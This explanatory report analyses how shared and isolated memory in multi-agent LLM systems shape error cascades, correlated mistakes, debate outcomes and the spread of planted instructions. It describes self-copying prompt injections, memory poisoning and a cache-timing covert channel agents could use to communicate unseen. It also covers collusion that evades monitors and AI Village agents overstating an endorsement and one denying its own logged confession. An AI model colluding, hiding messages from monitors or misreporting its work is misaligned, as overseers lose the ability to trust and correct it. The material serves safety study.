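# How shared and isolated memory affect collusion and the spread of errors among cooperating AI agents

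## What does it mean for agents to share memory or to keep it separate?

A multi-agent AI system is a group of programs, each built on a large language model, that divide a task among themselves. Companies use such systems to write software, search through documents and draft reports. Each agent needs a record of what it has found and done. The system's builder can put these records in a common store that all the agents read, or give each agent its own store. This choice affects how far one agent's mistake or an attacker's planted text spreads, and how easily the agents coordinate towards something the operator never intended.

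### Agents, context windows and memory

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program runs it in a loop, with tools and some memory, to carry out a task over many steps. The model writes a request, such as a web search or a file edit, and the program carries it out and feeds back the result. The model then writes its next request. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent in much the same way.

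At each step, the model works from its context window, a limited amount of text measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An agent's window holds its standing instructions, descriptions of its tools, the messages so far, the results of earlier tool calls and any documents the program has loaded. The model can use only what is in the window and what it learned during training. Its recall gets worse well before the window is full, which Anthropic calls context rot.

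Agents keep text outside the context window and bring some of it back when they need it. The program can search the stored text before the model runs and paste in the passages it finds, or the window can hold only file names and links, which the model opens with a tool. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does both. It loads a file of project notes at the start and searches for the rest as it works.

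*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts what agents store by its use. Factual memory holds knowledge about users and the world, experiential memory holds lessons from earlier tasks, and working memory holds the material of the current task. Most of it is ordinary text, though some systems keep memory in the model's weights or internal numerical states, which people cannot read directly. In the survey's notation, agent *i* chooses an action *a* = π*ᵢ*(*o*, *m*, *Q*), where *Q* is the task, *o* is what the agent currently observes and *m* is what it has retrieved from memory. The retrieval function *R* picks relevant entries from a store *M*, so *m* = *R*(*M*, *o*, *Q*). Memory is shared when several agents retrieve from the same *M* and at least one of them can write to it. It is isolated, or private, when agent *i* has a store *Mᵢ* that no other agent can read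 or write.

### The main arrangements

Suppose three agents are preparing a report for a city council on replacing diesel buses with electric ones. A searcher collects prices, an analyst works out the costs and a writer drafts the text. Early on, the searcher misreads a tender document and records the price of a bus as €450,000 instead of €540,000.

The simplest arrangement puts all three agents into one conversation. *GroupChat*, a documentation page for AG2, a toolkit that connects agents, describes a manager that picks the next speaker and broadcasts each message to everyone else. In an example from Microsoft (2024), a user who tells agent A that they like blue has in effect told agent B as well. In the bus team, the analyst and the writer see the wrong price as soon as the searcher posts it, along with anything the searcher wrote about where it came from.

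A blackboard is a common workspace where agents post partial results for all to read. *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (Nii, 1986) traces the idea to Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system developed between 1971 and 1976. Recognising a sentence required knowledge of sounds, syllables, words and grammar, and the designers put each kind into an independent program. These programs communicated through one global database, the blackboard (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*). A program might post the hypothesis that a stretch of sound was the word "tell", with its position in time and a credibility rating. The posting could then trigger another program that built a phrase on it. A rival hypothesis, "till", could remain on the blackboard too until other evidence decided between them. The blackboard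 therefore both stored the unfinished solution and carried messages between the programs.

Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, rebuilt the blackboard architecture with language models. A control unit reads the board and picks which agents act next. Each chosen agent receives the whole board as its prompt and writes its output back. The agents have no memory of their own, although two that contradict each other can argue in a private space before they post again. The system averaged 81.7% over six benchmarks, compared with 80.6% for the best fixed-structure team, so agents can evidently work without private memory. The margin does not measure what the shared board contributed, because the systems also differed in their roles and in how they chose which agents act.

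MetaGPT, another multi-agent system, has a message pool where agents publish messages and subscribe to the kinds they want. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) object in *Always-On Agents* that the pool has no way to delete or revoke an entry. If the searcher publishes a correction, the wrong price stays in the pool alongside it.

A shared vector store is more selective. It represents the meaning of each text as a list of numbers and answers a query with the texts whose lists are closest to the query's own. All three agents may have access to everything in the store, but each sees only what its own queries retrieve. When the analyst asks about purchase prices, it gets the €450,000 figure, which the writer may never see because it asks about noise and air quality.

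Shared files are the simplest form of shared memory. The analyst enters the price in a spreadsheet and the writer copies the total, perhaps without any provenance (a record of who wrote the number and what it came from). Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a manual page for running several coding agents, warns that two agents editing the same file overwrite each other's work.

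Private memory with summaries is at the other end. A main agent, the orchestrator, divides the task among sub-agents with clean context windows. According to Anthropic's guide, a sub-agent may go through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. The bus searcher would pass on one line about the price but not the tender document, which offers the best chance of noticing the misreading.

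Many systems combine private and shared memory. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) describes a hybrid in which each agent keeps its own record of particular episodes, while working procedures and statistics about the team go into a shared store. In this design, the searcher's log of the tender document would stay private, but a general lesson about how to read tender documents would reach every agent, whether or not it was correct.

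Besides its memory stores, a system has a topology, the pattern of who can send messages to whom. In a star, all messages pass through one coordinator. In a chain, the searcher reports to the analyst and the analyst to the writer. In a mesh, every agent can message every other agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a failure in a mesh may pass through several agents before anyone notices it, and advises builders to attach an identifying code to every task so that they can trace the failure back.

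### Four questions inside one

"Shared or isolated" runs together four questions that a builder can answer separately.

An entry can influence only the agents that can read it, and mistakes or planted text can come only from those who can write to the memory. If all three bus agents can read a style guide but only the operator can edit it, they share the guide, but it carries nothing from one agent to another. How long an entry lasts matters just as much. If the program wipes a shared scratchpad after each report, the wrong price is erased too, whereas a permanent store can carry it into next year's budget. What the overseer can see does not follow from what the agents can see. An operator may be able to read every agent's private notes but unable to make sense of a shared store that holds numerical states instead of text.

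Claude Code's agent teams share some memory and keep some separate. According to Anthropic's manual, each member has its own context window and does not inherit the lead agent's conversation. Members with the right tools can all see and claim items on one task list, and any member can send a message to any other's mailbox, which is a file on the user's disk. The team's configuration disappears at the end of the session, but the task list stays. The user can open any member's transcript. Calling this team's memory "isolated" would therefore describe the context windows but not the task list, and would leave out the user's access to the transcripts.

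*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) divides the question slightly differently, into who may read an entry, which version is current, where the entry came from and how it moves between agents. The question of versions is a useful addition because two agents with equal access to a store may still work from different prices if one read it before a price was corrected and the other read it afterward.

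### Isolation as a property of the whole system

Agents with private memory stores can still pass information to each other through other agents, stores, tools or services. These connections can be drawn as a graph in which each agent, store, tool and service is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another wherever something the first one writes can reach the second. Agent B is isolated from agent A only if no path of arrows leads from A to B.

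A single read is enough to extend a path, because any text in an agent's context window can affect what it writes next. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes this effect among tools inside a single agent. Their results accumulate in one context, so one tool's output can influence the next. None of the agents in the study had a deliberate policy against this.

Under this definition, one agent can be isolated from another but not the other way around. In a one-way chain, for example, the searcher is isolated from the writer, but the writer still receives information from the searcher. In a star, no agent is isolated if the orchestrator passes on what it receives, even when each agent has a private memory. The searcher's summary reaches the analyst indirectly when the orchestrator puts the price from it into the analyst's instructions.

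Agents with separate memory stores can also pass information through what they observe. In the notation of Hu and colleagues, an agent's action depends on its observation *o* as well as its memory, and other agents' actions can change what it observes. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) handles this by giving each agent a fixed slice of the system's data and no channel for messages. Information can then pass from one agent to another only through a data field in both their slices. This guarantee fails if even one tool reads a field outside its agent's slice.

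A cache is an ordinary example of such a tool. Suppose the operator of the bus team gives all three agents private memories and forbids messages between the searcher and the analyst. Both use the same document service, which extracts answers from long files and keeps each answer for an hour to save money. The searcher asks for the price of a bus. This time the service misreads the document and stores €450,000. Twenty minutes later the analyst asks the same question and receives the stored answer. The operator sees two isolated agents agree on a price and takes this as confirmation, although both answers came from a single reading of the document.

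Agents could also use the same cache to communicate deliberately, because a stored answer comes back faster than a fresh one. If the two agents had agreed on a list of ten documents, the searcher could request some of them, and the analyst could then request all ten and tell from the response times which were already stored. The analyst would receive ten yes-or-no signals without the agents exchanging any text. Security engineers call this a covert channel, which is a route for passing information through something not meant for communication. Agents may also find cruder routes. In 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents built shared message boards.

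Tests can easily miss information that an agent carries from one task to a later one. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the case of an agent that stores one user's budget and later sends it to another user. Benchmarks typically reset the agent's context between tasks, so this leak does not appear in them.

Even perfect isolation would not make agents independent. If the tender document contains a misprint, all three agents can record the wrong price even if no information passes between them. Copies of the same model may also misread the same table in the same way. These are correlated errors, mistakes that agents make together more often than they would by chance, and separating the agents' memories does not remove their common causes.

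### Why builders share memory, and why they separate it

Hu and colleagues report that in most early multi-agent systems, each agent kept its own memory and exchanged messages with the others. As a result, agents repeated one another's work, had only part of the information, and needed a great deal of communication. Shared memory reduced the duplication and helped teams plan and hand over work, but it also filled with clutter, and agents interfered with one another when writing to it.

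Agents usually read fewer tokens when they keep their memories separate. Suppose each of the three bus agents writes ten messages of 500 tokens and rereads its record before each message. If they share a history, the team reads 500 × (0 + 1 + … + 29) = 217,500 tokens. If each agent rereads only its own messages, the team reads 3 × 500 × (0 + 1 + … + 9) = 67,500 tokens, not counting any summaries. But Han and Zhang's blackboard system, which uses shared memory, had the second-lowest token use among the systems they compared on a mathematics benchmark, partly because a "cleaner" agent deletes redundant messages and the agents keep no private histories.

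Privacy is the other reason to keep memory separate. *AIM* (2026), which proposes a memory system with private and shared tiers, cites MEXTRA, an attack that extracted private information from an agent's memory without access to the system's internals. Such an attack can extract more from a store that holds more people's data.

### Errors, injections and collusion

Error propagation is the spread of one agent's mistake into other agents' work, as when the analyst multiplies €450,000 by the number of buses. The spread is unintended, and any agent that checks the tender document can stop it. When more agents can read the mistake, there are more chances to copy it but also more chances to catch it, and experiments are needed to show which effect is larger.

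Prompt injection is text planted in something an agent reads that the agent then obeys as an instruction. A web page about buses, for example, might contain a hidden line telling agents to recommend a certain manufacturer. If the line also gets each agent to pass it on, the injection is an infection. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, observe that messages between agents can be forwarded, summarized and stored, which lets one local failure become a failure of the system. An additional agent that could have caught an honest mistake may instead obey an injection, because the text was written to make agents do so. How long an entry stays in memory also matters more with injections, since Ding and colleagues note that a poisoned entry can take effect long after the attacker's session has ended.

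Collusion is coordination between agents towards an end that the operator did not intend. For example, two of the bus agents might agree to report a check that neither has made. Here the agents supply the content, and they may look for communication channels that the builder did not plan. They may not need a channel at all, since tacit collusion arises without exchanging messages about it. Removing a shared memory store could therefore leave the agreement intact but remove the place where a monitor (a person or program that watches for unwanted behaviour) would have seen it.

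## When do agents that see one another's work correct mistakes, and when do they copy them?

Whether an agent corrects or copies another agent's wrong answer depends largely on whether it also sees the evidence behind that answer.

### Voting, copying and pooling evidence

Suppose 11 agents must choose between two answers that look equally likely at the outset. Each agent has its own piece of evidence, which points to the right answer with probability 0.7. The agents work in isolation, and the operator takes a majority vote. The group is then wrong whenever five or fewer agents are right:

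P(wrong) = Σ C(11, *k*) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.078, summed over *k* = 0, 1, …, 5

Here C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to pick which *k* agents are right. A single agent errs 30% of the time, while the vote errs only 7.8% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters judge independently and each is more often right than wrong, a majority is more reliable than any one of them, and its error rate falls towards zero as the group grows. With 101 of these agents, the majority's error rate would be below 0.01%.

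Suppose the same agents now answer one after another, and each can read the earlier answers in a shared log but not the evidence behind them. The first agent's evidence favours A, so it answers A, and the second agent does the same. If the third agent's evidence favours B, it has one clue for B and two for A, so it sensibly copies the earlier answers. The fourth agent can work out that the third would have answered A whatever its evidence was. Besides its own evidence, it therefore has only the first two answers to go on, and it copies them as well. *Observational Learning with a Budget* (2025) defines an information cascade as the point where an agent's decision no longer depends on its own evidence. Answers logged after that point add no new information.

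If the first two agents disagree, the count is tied and the next two are in the same position as the first two. Both agents in a pair are right with probability 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.09; otherwise they disagree. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 15.5%, twice the error rate of the isolated vote. For exactly 11 agents the figure is 15.7%, because the first ten answers are tied 1.3% of the time and the last agent then decides. The cascade begins after three or four answers on average, so adding a thousand more agents would not help.

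Abhijit Banerjee published a theory of this kind in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. In the second model, an agent whose evidence conflicts with a one-answer lead tosses a coin, whereas the agents above keep to their own evidence. The coin tosses make early answers less informative and raise the chance of a wrong cascade to 24.7%.

If the agents post their evidence as well as their answers, whoever reads the whole log can count all 11 clues, and the error rate returns to 7.8%. In this model, a shared log does harm only when it holds conclusions without the evidence for them, such as a bus price without the tender page it came from.

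Language models do not follow the theory exactly. *Steering the Herd* (2025) found that they overreact to evidence that contradicts their existing beliefs, so a cascade among them needs a stronger public consensus to start. This makes the group less likely to settle on a wrong answer. If the agents above began copying only at a lead of three, a long enough sequence would settle on the wrong answer with probability 0.3³/(0.7³ + 0.3³), or 7.3%.

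It does not protect them fully, though. In the experiment behind *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents took turns choosing and rating items from a shared catalog, and each saw how often earlier agents had recommended every item. The researchers repeated the same setup several times, compared the outcomes with those of agents that saw no counts, and found herding. A popularity count is close to the simplest form of shared memory, since it records agents' conclusions without any of their reasons.

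### When agents make the same mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that the agents err independently. Suppose instead that on half of the questions they all read the evidence the same way, so they are either all right (70% of the time) or all wrong (30%). A vote among the isolated agents is then wrong 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 7.8% = 18.9% of the time.

| Arrangement | Independent mistakes | Common reading on half of the questions |
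| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated agents, majority vote | 7.8% | 18.9% |
| Answers in turn, earlier answers visible | 15.5% | 22.8% |
| All evidence pooled | 7.8% | 18.9% |

Isolation still helps, but its advantage over the cascade has fallen from about eight percentage points to four. Once the agents share a reading on roughly 35% of questions, a vote among them is no more reliable than a cascade of agents that make errors independently.

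Real models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On a leaderboard of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On a larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern has held, today's stronger models are less independent of one another than the ones in the study.

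When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

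Models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters under the standard formula for averaging correlated estimates, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of forecasters and *r* is their average correlation. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to 2.1.

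An operator running several copies of one model would therefore probably gain more from giving them different source documents than from separating their memories, because the calculation depends on separate evidence.

### Does debate beat voting?

In a multi-agent debate, agents answer separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds, usually ending with a vote. The agents share a memory that lasts for one question and may contain reasoning as well as conclusions, so debate should avoid the worst of the cascade problem.

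*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measured what discussion adds by comparing a vote taken before it with votes taken afterwards. The experiments used five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, an immediate vote 76.9% and the best form of debate 73.8%. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. Longer debates were mostly no better. On arithmetic, Qwen's immediate vote scored 99%, but the score fell to 76% after two rounds in which every agent read all the others' answers, and to 67% after five. Debate did slightly better than voting on some benchmarks, including professional medicine, and a larger Qwen model did about equally well with either method.

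Choi and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a model in which each agent keeps a tally for each possible answer. Suppose an agent's tally is 7 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one, so that it answers correctly with probability 0.7. It then reads the answers of five other agents and adds one to the matching tally for each. If the other agents are equally reliable, they contribute 3.5 right answers and 1.5 wrong ones on average. The expected tally is then 10.5 to 4.5, which still gives a probability of 0.7. This makes the probability a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current one. A single debate may move the agents towards the right answer or away from it, but these movements cancel out on average.

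This explains why individual agents do not improve. It may also explain why the final vote can get worse, since agents become more alike after reading one another's answers, and the vote then combines fewer independent opinions. However, the arithmetic result of 67% looks worse than neutral mixing would predict, because it is below the 81.4% of a single agent.

The proof assumes that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this proof with a 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues (not the Hu and colleagues who surveyed agent memory). In their model, if one response in the pool is strongly consistent with the truth, the expected accuracy of the next round is higher than it would be without that response. The two theorems are compatible because they differ only in whether they assume agents recognise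 a correct answer. Recognising a correct answer should be easier for an equation, where an agent can substitute the answer back in, than for a fact it half remembers.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, turn the disagreement into bookkeeping. The gain of debate over voting is

*G* = *H* × *R* + *N* × *I* − *V* × *L*

*H* is the share of questions where at least one agent starts with the right answer but the vote misses it, and *R* is the fraction of these that debate corrects. *N* is the share where no agent starts with the right answer, and *I* is the fraction of these that the agents solve together. *V* is the share where the vote was already right, and *L* is the fraction of these that debate makes wrong.

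When a vote among agents already gets most questions right, debate can correct few answers but spoil many. For example, the vote might get 75 of 100 questions right. On 15 others, at least one agent has the right answer but is outvoted, and on the last 10 no agent has it. If debate recovers 40% of the 15, solves one of the 10 and spoils 4% of the 75, it gains 6 + 1 − 3 = 4 questions. If it spoils 10% of the 75 instead, it loses half a question overall.

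In experiments with Qwen3-4B, ordinary debate averaged 74.8% accuracy across eight test sets, while a vote among 20 answers from the same model averaged 71.6% with about the same amount of computing. About 2.5 points of debate's 3.2-point advantage come from one set of 60 questions on morality, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Over the other seven sets, the average gain is 0.8 points. Qwen2.5-3B, an older and smaller model, gained almost nothing from debate.

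Choi and colleagues tried to steer agents towards the truth by locking in every correct answer as soon as an agent gave it. After five rounds, this raised Qwen's average from 70.8% to 82.9%, but the method requires knowing the answers in advance. A realistic substitute, in which agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority, reached 76.3% after two rounds, just short of the plain vote.

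*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proposes weighting answers by the agents' stated confidence, and proves that this raises expected accuracy if confident answers are more often right. That condition matters when agents' mistakes are correlated. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 hard science questions and found that GPT-4.1 and the Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answer, both with high confidence. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but when it happens, confidence weighting would give the shared mistake more influence.

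### Divided work

The agents in these experiments all answer the same question, so the others can outvote an agent that makes a mistake. Most teams of agents instead divide a job into parts. If only the search agent looks up the bus price, the others have no price of their own to compare with it, and an error in any one part makes the final report wrong.

Suppose ten isolated agents each produce one part of a result, and each part has a 5% chance of being wrong. If any wrong part makes the whole result wrong, the result fails 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of the time. If a checker catches and repairs 80% of the errors, each part has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the result fails 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, of the time. The agents still cannot see one another's work, so the improvement comes entirely from checking.

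The checker has to be good at finding the particular mistakes the workers make. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model judging answers overrates models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. If the checker catches only 40% of mistakes instead of 80% because it makes some of the same ones, the ten-part job fails 26% of the time.

The largest controlled comparison of team structures is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran 260 configurations of models, tasks and structures, with the same tools and prompts and matched computing budgets. The tasks ranged from financial analysis to software repair. A single agent served as the baseline for four kinds of team:

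- Independent agents worked separately, and a final step pasted their outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote.
- Centralized teams had an orchestrator that assigned the work and cross-checked the results.
- Decentralized teams debated among themselves.
- Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and also let the agents message one another.

The study's best-known numbers are error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralized ones, with the single agent set at 1. The factor is an estimate, based on the text in the execution logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. A factor of 17.2 therefore does not mean that independent teams make 17 times as many mistakes. The definition is also hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that independent agents had no coordination failures because they did not coordinate.

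A second measure in the paper divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's, and it ranges from about 1.1 to 1.3. Overall success rates were 46.6% for the single agent, 37.0% for independent teams and 46.3% for centralized teams, so independent teams failed about 1.18 times as often as the single agent, and centralized teams failed about as often. The difference is meaningful, but much smaller than a reader might infer from the 17.2 figure.

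The comparison also cannot show what effect isolation had, because the independent agents lacked a checker and a vote as well as shared information. A checker alone can cut a 40% failure rate to 10%, as calculated above, and the comparison did not include an isolated team with a good checker.

Error amplification did not significantly predict performance in the paper's own regression either (*p* = 0.658). It did interact significantly with the single agent's success rate (*p* = 0.022), with greater estimated harm on tasks that one agent already did well, but this was one of 19 effects tested and was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The regression could hardly have isolated the effect anyway, because each structure has a single amplification value for all six benchmarks, which makes amplification difficult to separate from anything else that differs between the structures.

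The kind of task mattered more. On financial analysis, where agents could study filings, news and operations separately, centralized teams did 81% better than a single agent, and even teams of independent agents did 57% better. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, every team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. One centralized team assigned separate agents to look up a recipe, check the inventory and craft the item, even though the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory.

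*CoMemBench* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of memory. It kept the agents, tools, planned handovers and scoring the same, and varied only how much of one another's material the agents could see beyond those handovers. On tasks in software repositories, agents that saw only their own material and the planned handovers never completed a job. Giving them the full context raised the success rate to 16%, and a shared searchable store raised it to 18%. But the agents also became worse at keeping information within the task and situation it applied to, and their score for this fell from 89.4 to 71.9 with full context and to 73.9 with the searchable store. Shared memory did not help on formal mathematics, where agents solved no tasks with any of the memory systems.

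Theory has so far added little to this comparison. *Modeling Response Consistency in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Helmi, 2025) derives formulas in which shared context scores higher than separate contexts, but it reports no experiment. Its "shared" case is a single agent that handles every topic, so the paper does not model agents that read one another's work. The result also follows from how the score is defined. With two topics and no misleading statements, the shared memory scores 1 − *e*^(−2*x*) and the separate memories score (1 − *e*^(−*x*))², which is lower for every *x* above zero, where *x* is the expected number of statements about each topic within the memory's time span.

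At *x* = 1 these come to 0.86 and 0.40. The first is the probability that the memory holds at least one statement on either topic, whereas the second requires at least one on both. If the shared memory also needed both, its probability would also be 0.40. The formulas reflect a sensible concern that noise in one agent's private context is hard for another agent to correct, but they assume the size of the effect.

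### Mistakes that stay in memory

A wrong answer in a debate disappears when the debate ends, unless an agent writes it down. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, examines what happens when one does. The researchers first put multiple-choice questions to 13 models individually, then asked again after placing each model in a conversation where the other agents all argued for the same wrong answer. GPT-5's error rate rose from 17.6% to 36.0%, and Qwen3-235B's from 25.5% to 68.9%. Both models made even more errors when the other agents played roles, such as an expert who endorses the false answer or a doubter who gradually comes to accept it.

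The researchers tested whether the false belief lasted by having the agent summarize the conversation and later answer the question again using only the summary. Of the questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly on its own, it got 27.4% wrong right after the conversation but only 3.0% wrong with the summary. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error rate barely fell, from 53.3% to 49.4%, and Llama3.1-8B's rose from 61.7% to 85.1%.

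These figures are for groups without roles. The long-term results for the role-playing groups are inconsistent. The paper reports that GPT-5 lost only 1.67% of its correct answers in those groups, which would make its total error rate at most 19%, but the paper gives that rate as 39.3%.

The experiment shows how far models yield when the other agents are unanimous, but it shows less about how honest mistakes spread, because the researchers told those agents to push a chosen falsehood. In that respect, it resembles an attacker planting text. Honest agents would often disagree or notice the mistake. Larger groups also did not always have a greater effect. In groups that played roles, the effect peaked at six agents, and with nine or more the models made fewer errors than they did alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that so much coordinated agreement made the models suspicious.

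Agents can reduce errors as they pass a text along if their job is to improve it and nobody is misleading them. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) ran 500 chains in which each agent refined the previous one's answer. In chains of three, a score for unsupported statements fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. But factual consistency and quality also fell slightly at each step, so the later agents may have removed some good material along with the unsupported statements.

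Stored examples can also pass on unstated habits. In the main experiment of *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026), an agent wrote four answers to each task, and an evaluator that preferred long answers chose which one to keep. A second agent, which had no such evaluator, then retrieved these examples while working on new tasks. Liu measured the distance between its results and those of an agent that used an unbiased store. This distance would be zero if the bias had no effect, but it was 13.18 (95% confidence interval 9.05 to 21.10). The bias was still detectable when 20% of the stored examples were biased. That was the lowest share tested, so the experiment does not show whether a smaller one would be harmless.

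The effect did not occur with every bias or model. A preference for answers that cite authorities did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs. The preference for length spread in an older DeepSeek model, but not in the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro or in a single run with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A preference for length is also fairly harmless, and how a wrong fact would spread through the same store is still unknown.

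When a model summarized the examples before storing them, the distance fell from 13.18 to 2.03, which is unsurprising because summarizing shortens text. Summaries can also remove doubts. Christine Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how this happens in the AI Village, a long-running project in which up to 27 agents pursue common goals, share a group chat and keep their own memory files. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory, and it condenses the file when it gets too long. A conclusion can survive several rounds of this after the uncertainty around it has gone.

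In one project, agents had built a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, and the charity Heifer International sent them a polite, probably automatic rejection. The agents took the reply as approval and wrote into memory that future messages should mention it. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. Anyone who reread the original email could have corrected the claim, but the agents were working from the memory entry.

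Even with access to the original record, agents do not always correct a mistake. In a game where some Village agents were secretly saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 posted in the group chat that it was a saboteur, then denied posting this. Another agent produced the timestamped logs. Sonnet kept denying it, some agents could not find the message, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologized for spreading unverified information. Posting the evidence, the remedy in the cascade calculation, therefore works only if agents give the evidence more weight than the discussion about it. The Village has no control group, so such cases cannot show how often agents fail to do this.

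Instructions can help agents resist group pressure. When Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o to decide on its own answer first and require a reason to change it, the share of correct answers it abandoned under pressure fell from 46.0% to 17.8%. Training also helped, but it could overcorrect. Before training, a Llama model abandoned 99.5% of its correct answers under pressure from a role-playing group. Training it only on examples of resisting false claims cut this to 18.2%, but the model then abandoned 38.5% of its correct answers when the other agents correctly agreed with it. Adding examples in which other agents gave good advice reduced that figure to 1.1%, while the share lost to false claims rose only slightly, to 21.5%.

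## How do planted instructions spread through common histories and private memories?

The false claims in Xu and colleagues' experiment came from agents that the researchers had told to lie. An outside attacker usually controls none of the agents, so they have to plant text where one of the agents will read it, such as a web page, a document or an email. How far the text spreads then depends on whether the other agents read it themselves or receive it secondhand.

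### Originals and copies

Suppose the searcher in the bus team opens a web page with a hidden instruction to recommend one manufacturer. If the team works from a common history that includes the page, all the agents read the instruction. If each agent has a private memory, the instruction reaches the analyst only if the searcher copies it into a message, and reaches the writer only if the analyst copies it again.

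In a chain of five agents with private memories, where each step succeeds with probability 0.8, the fifth agent obeys the planted instruction with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With a common history, the fifth agent reads the original instruction, so the probability is 80%. On average, four of the five agents obey the instruction when they share a history, compared with 2.7 when their memories are private.

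The advantage of isolation also depends on how many agents the attacker needs. If one is enough, perhaps because any of the five can send email, the attack succeeds 99.97% of the time with a common history (1 − 0.2⁵) and 80% of the time in the chain. If the attacker needs all five, it succeeds 33% of the time in both arrangements.

These figures assume that each agent's response to the instruction is independent of the others', but copies of one model tend to react to the same words in the same way. If the instruction works on either all of the copies or none, and each agent passes it on word for word, the fifth agent in the chain obeys it 80% of the time, the same as with a common history. Isolation therefore helps only to the extent that agents react differently or alter the text as they pass it on.

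Long-term memory adds two steps, because an agent has to store the planted text and later retrieve it before it can obey it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such attack, InjecMEM, succeeded in 76.6% of the cases where the agent retrieved the planted entry but in only 35.6% of all cases. These figures imply that the agent retrieved the entry about 46% of the time.

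### Agents in a line

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, compared the two routes using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first agent in a line read an email, PDF or web page that contained planted instructions. Later agents, such as a strategist, summarizer, editor and writer, refined its output. With "global messaging", every agent saw the complete message history. With "local messaging", each agent saw only part of the history from the agents before it. Lee and Tiwari combined 120 user requests with three kinds of attack (scams, manipulated content and malicious links) and counted an attack as successful if the last agent produced the malicious output without revealing the planted text. They tested data theft separately.

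Text that told each agent to copy it and pass it on succeeded about 20% less often with local messaging than with global messaging. Lee and Tiwari explain that with local messaging, the text stops spreading if one agent fails to pass it on, but with global messaging, later agents can still find it in the history.

This drop is much smaller than the fall from 80% to 33% in the five-agent example. If the 20% is a proportional loss accumulated over four handovers, each handover worked about 95% of the time. But strict isolation would probably have a larger effect than the experiment shows, because agents with local messaging still saw some of the earlier history.

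Isolation was much more effective against text that didn't tell agents to keep copying it. Lee and Tiwari also planted text that only told the first agent to give the second one an order. With local messaging, this version rarely spread past two agents. With global messaging and GPT-4o, the self-copying version succeeded only about 14% more often. When the aim was to steal data and the team had more than three agents, the simpler version did about 8% better, probably because the agents didn't also have to reproduce the text. With GPT-3.5, however, self-copying roughly tripled the success rate even under global messaging.

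The attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against the weaker GPT-3.5. When self-copying attacks failed, GPT-4o had ignored the planted text in 66% of cases and GPT-3.5 in only 9%. GPT-3.5 more often garbled the text, did nothing or made some other error. Better models may therefore be harder to fool but also pass the planted text on more reliably once an attack has worked.

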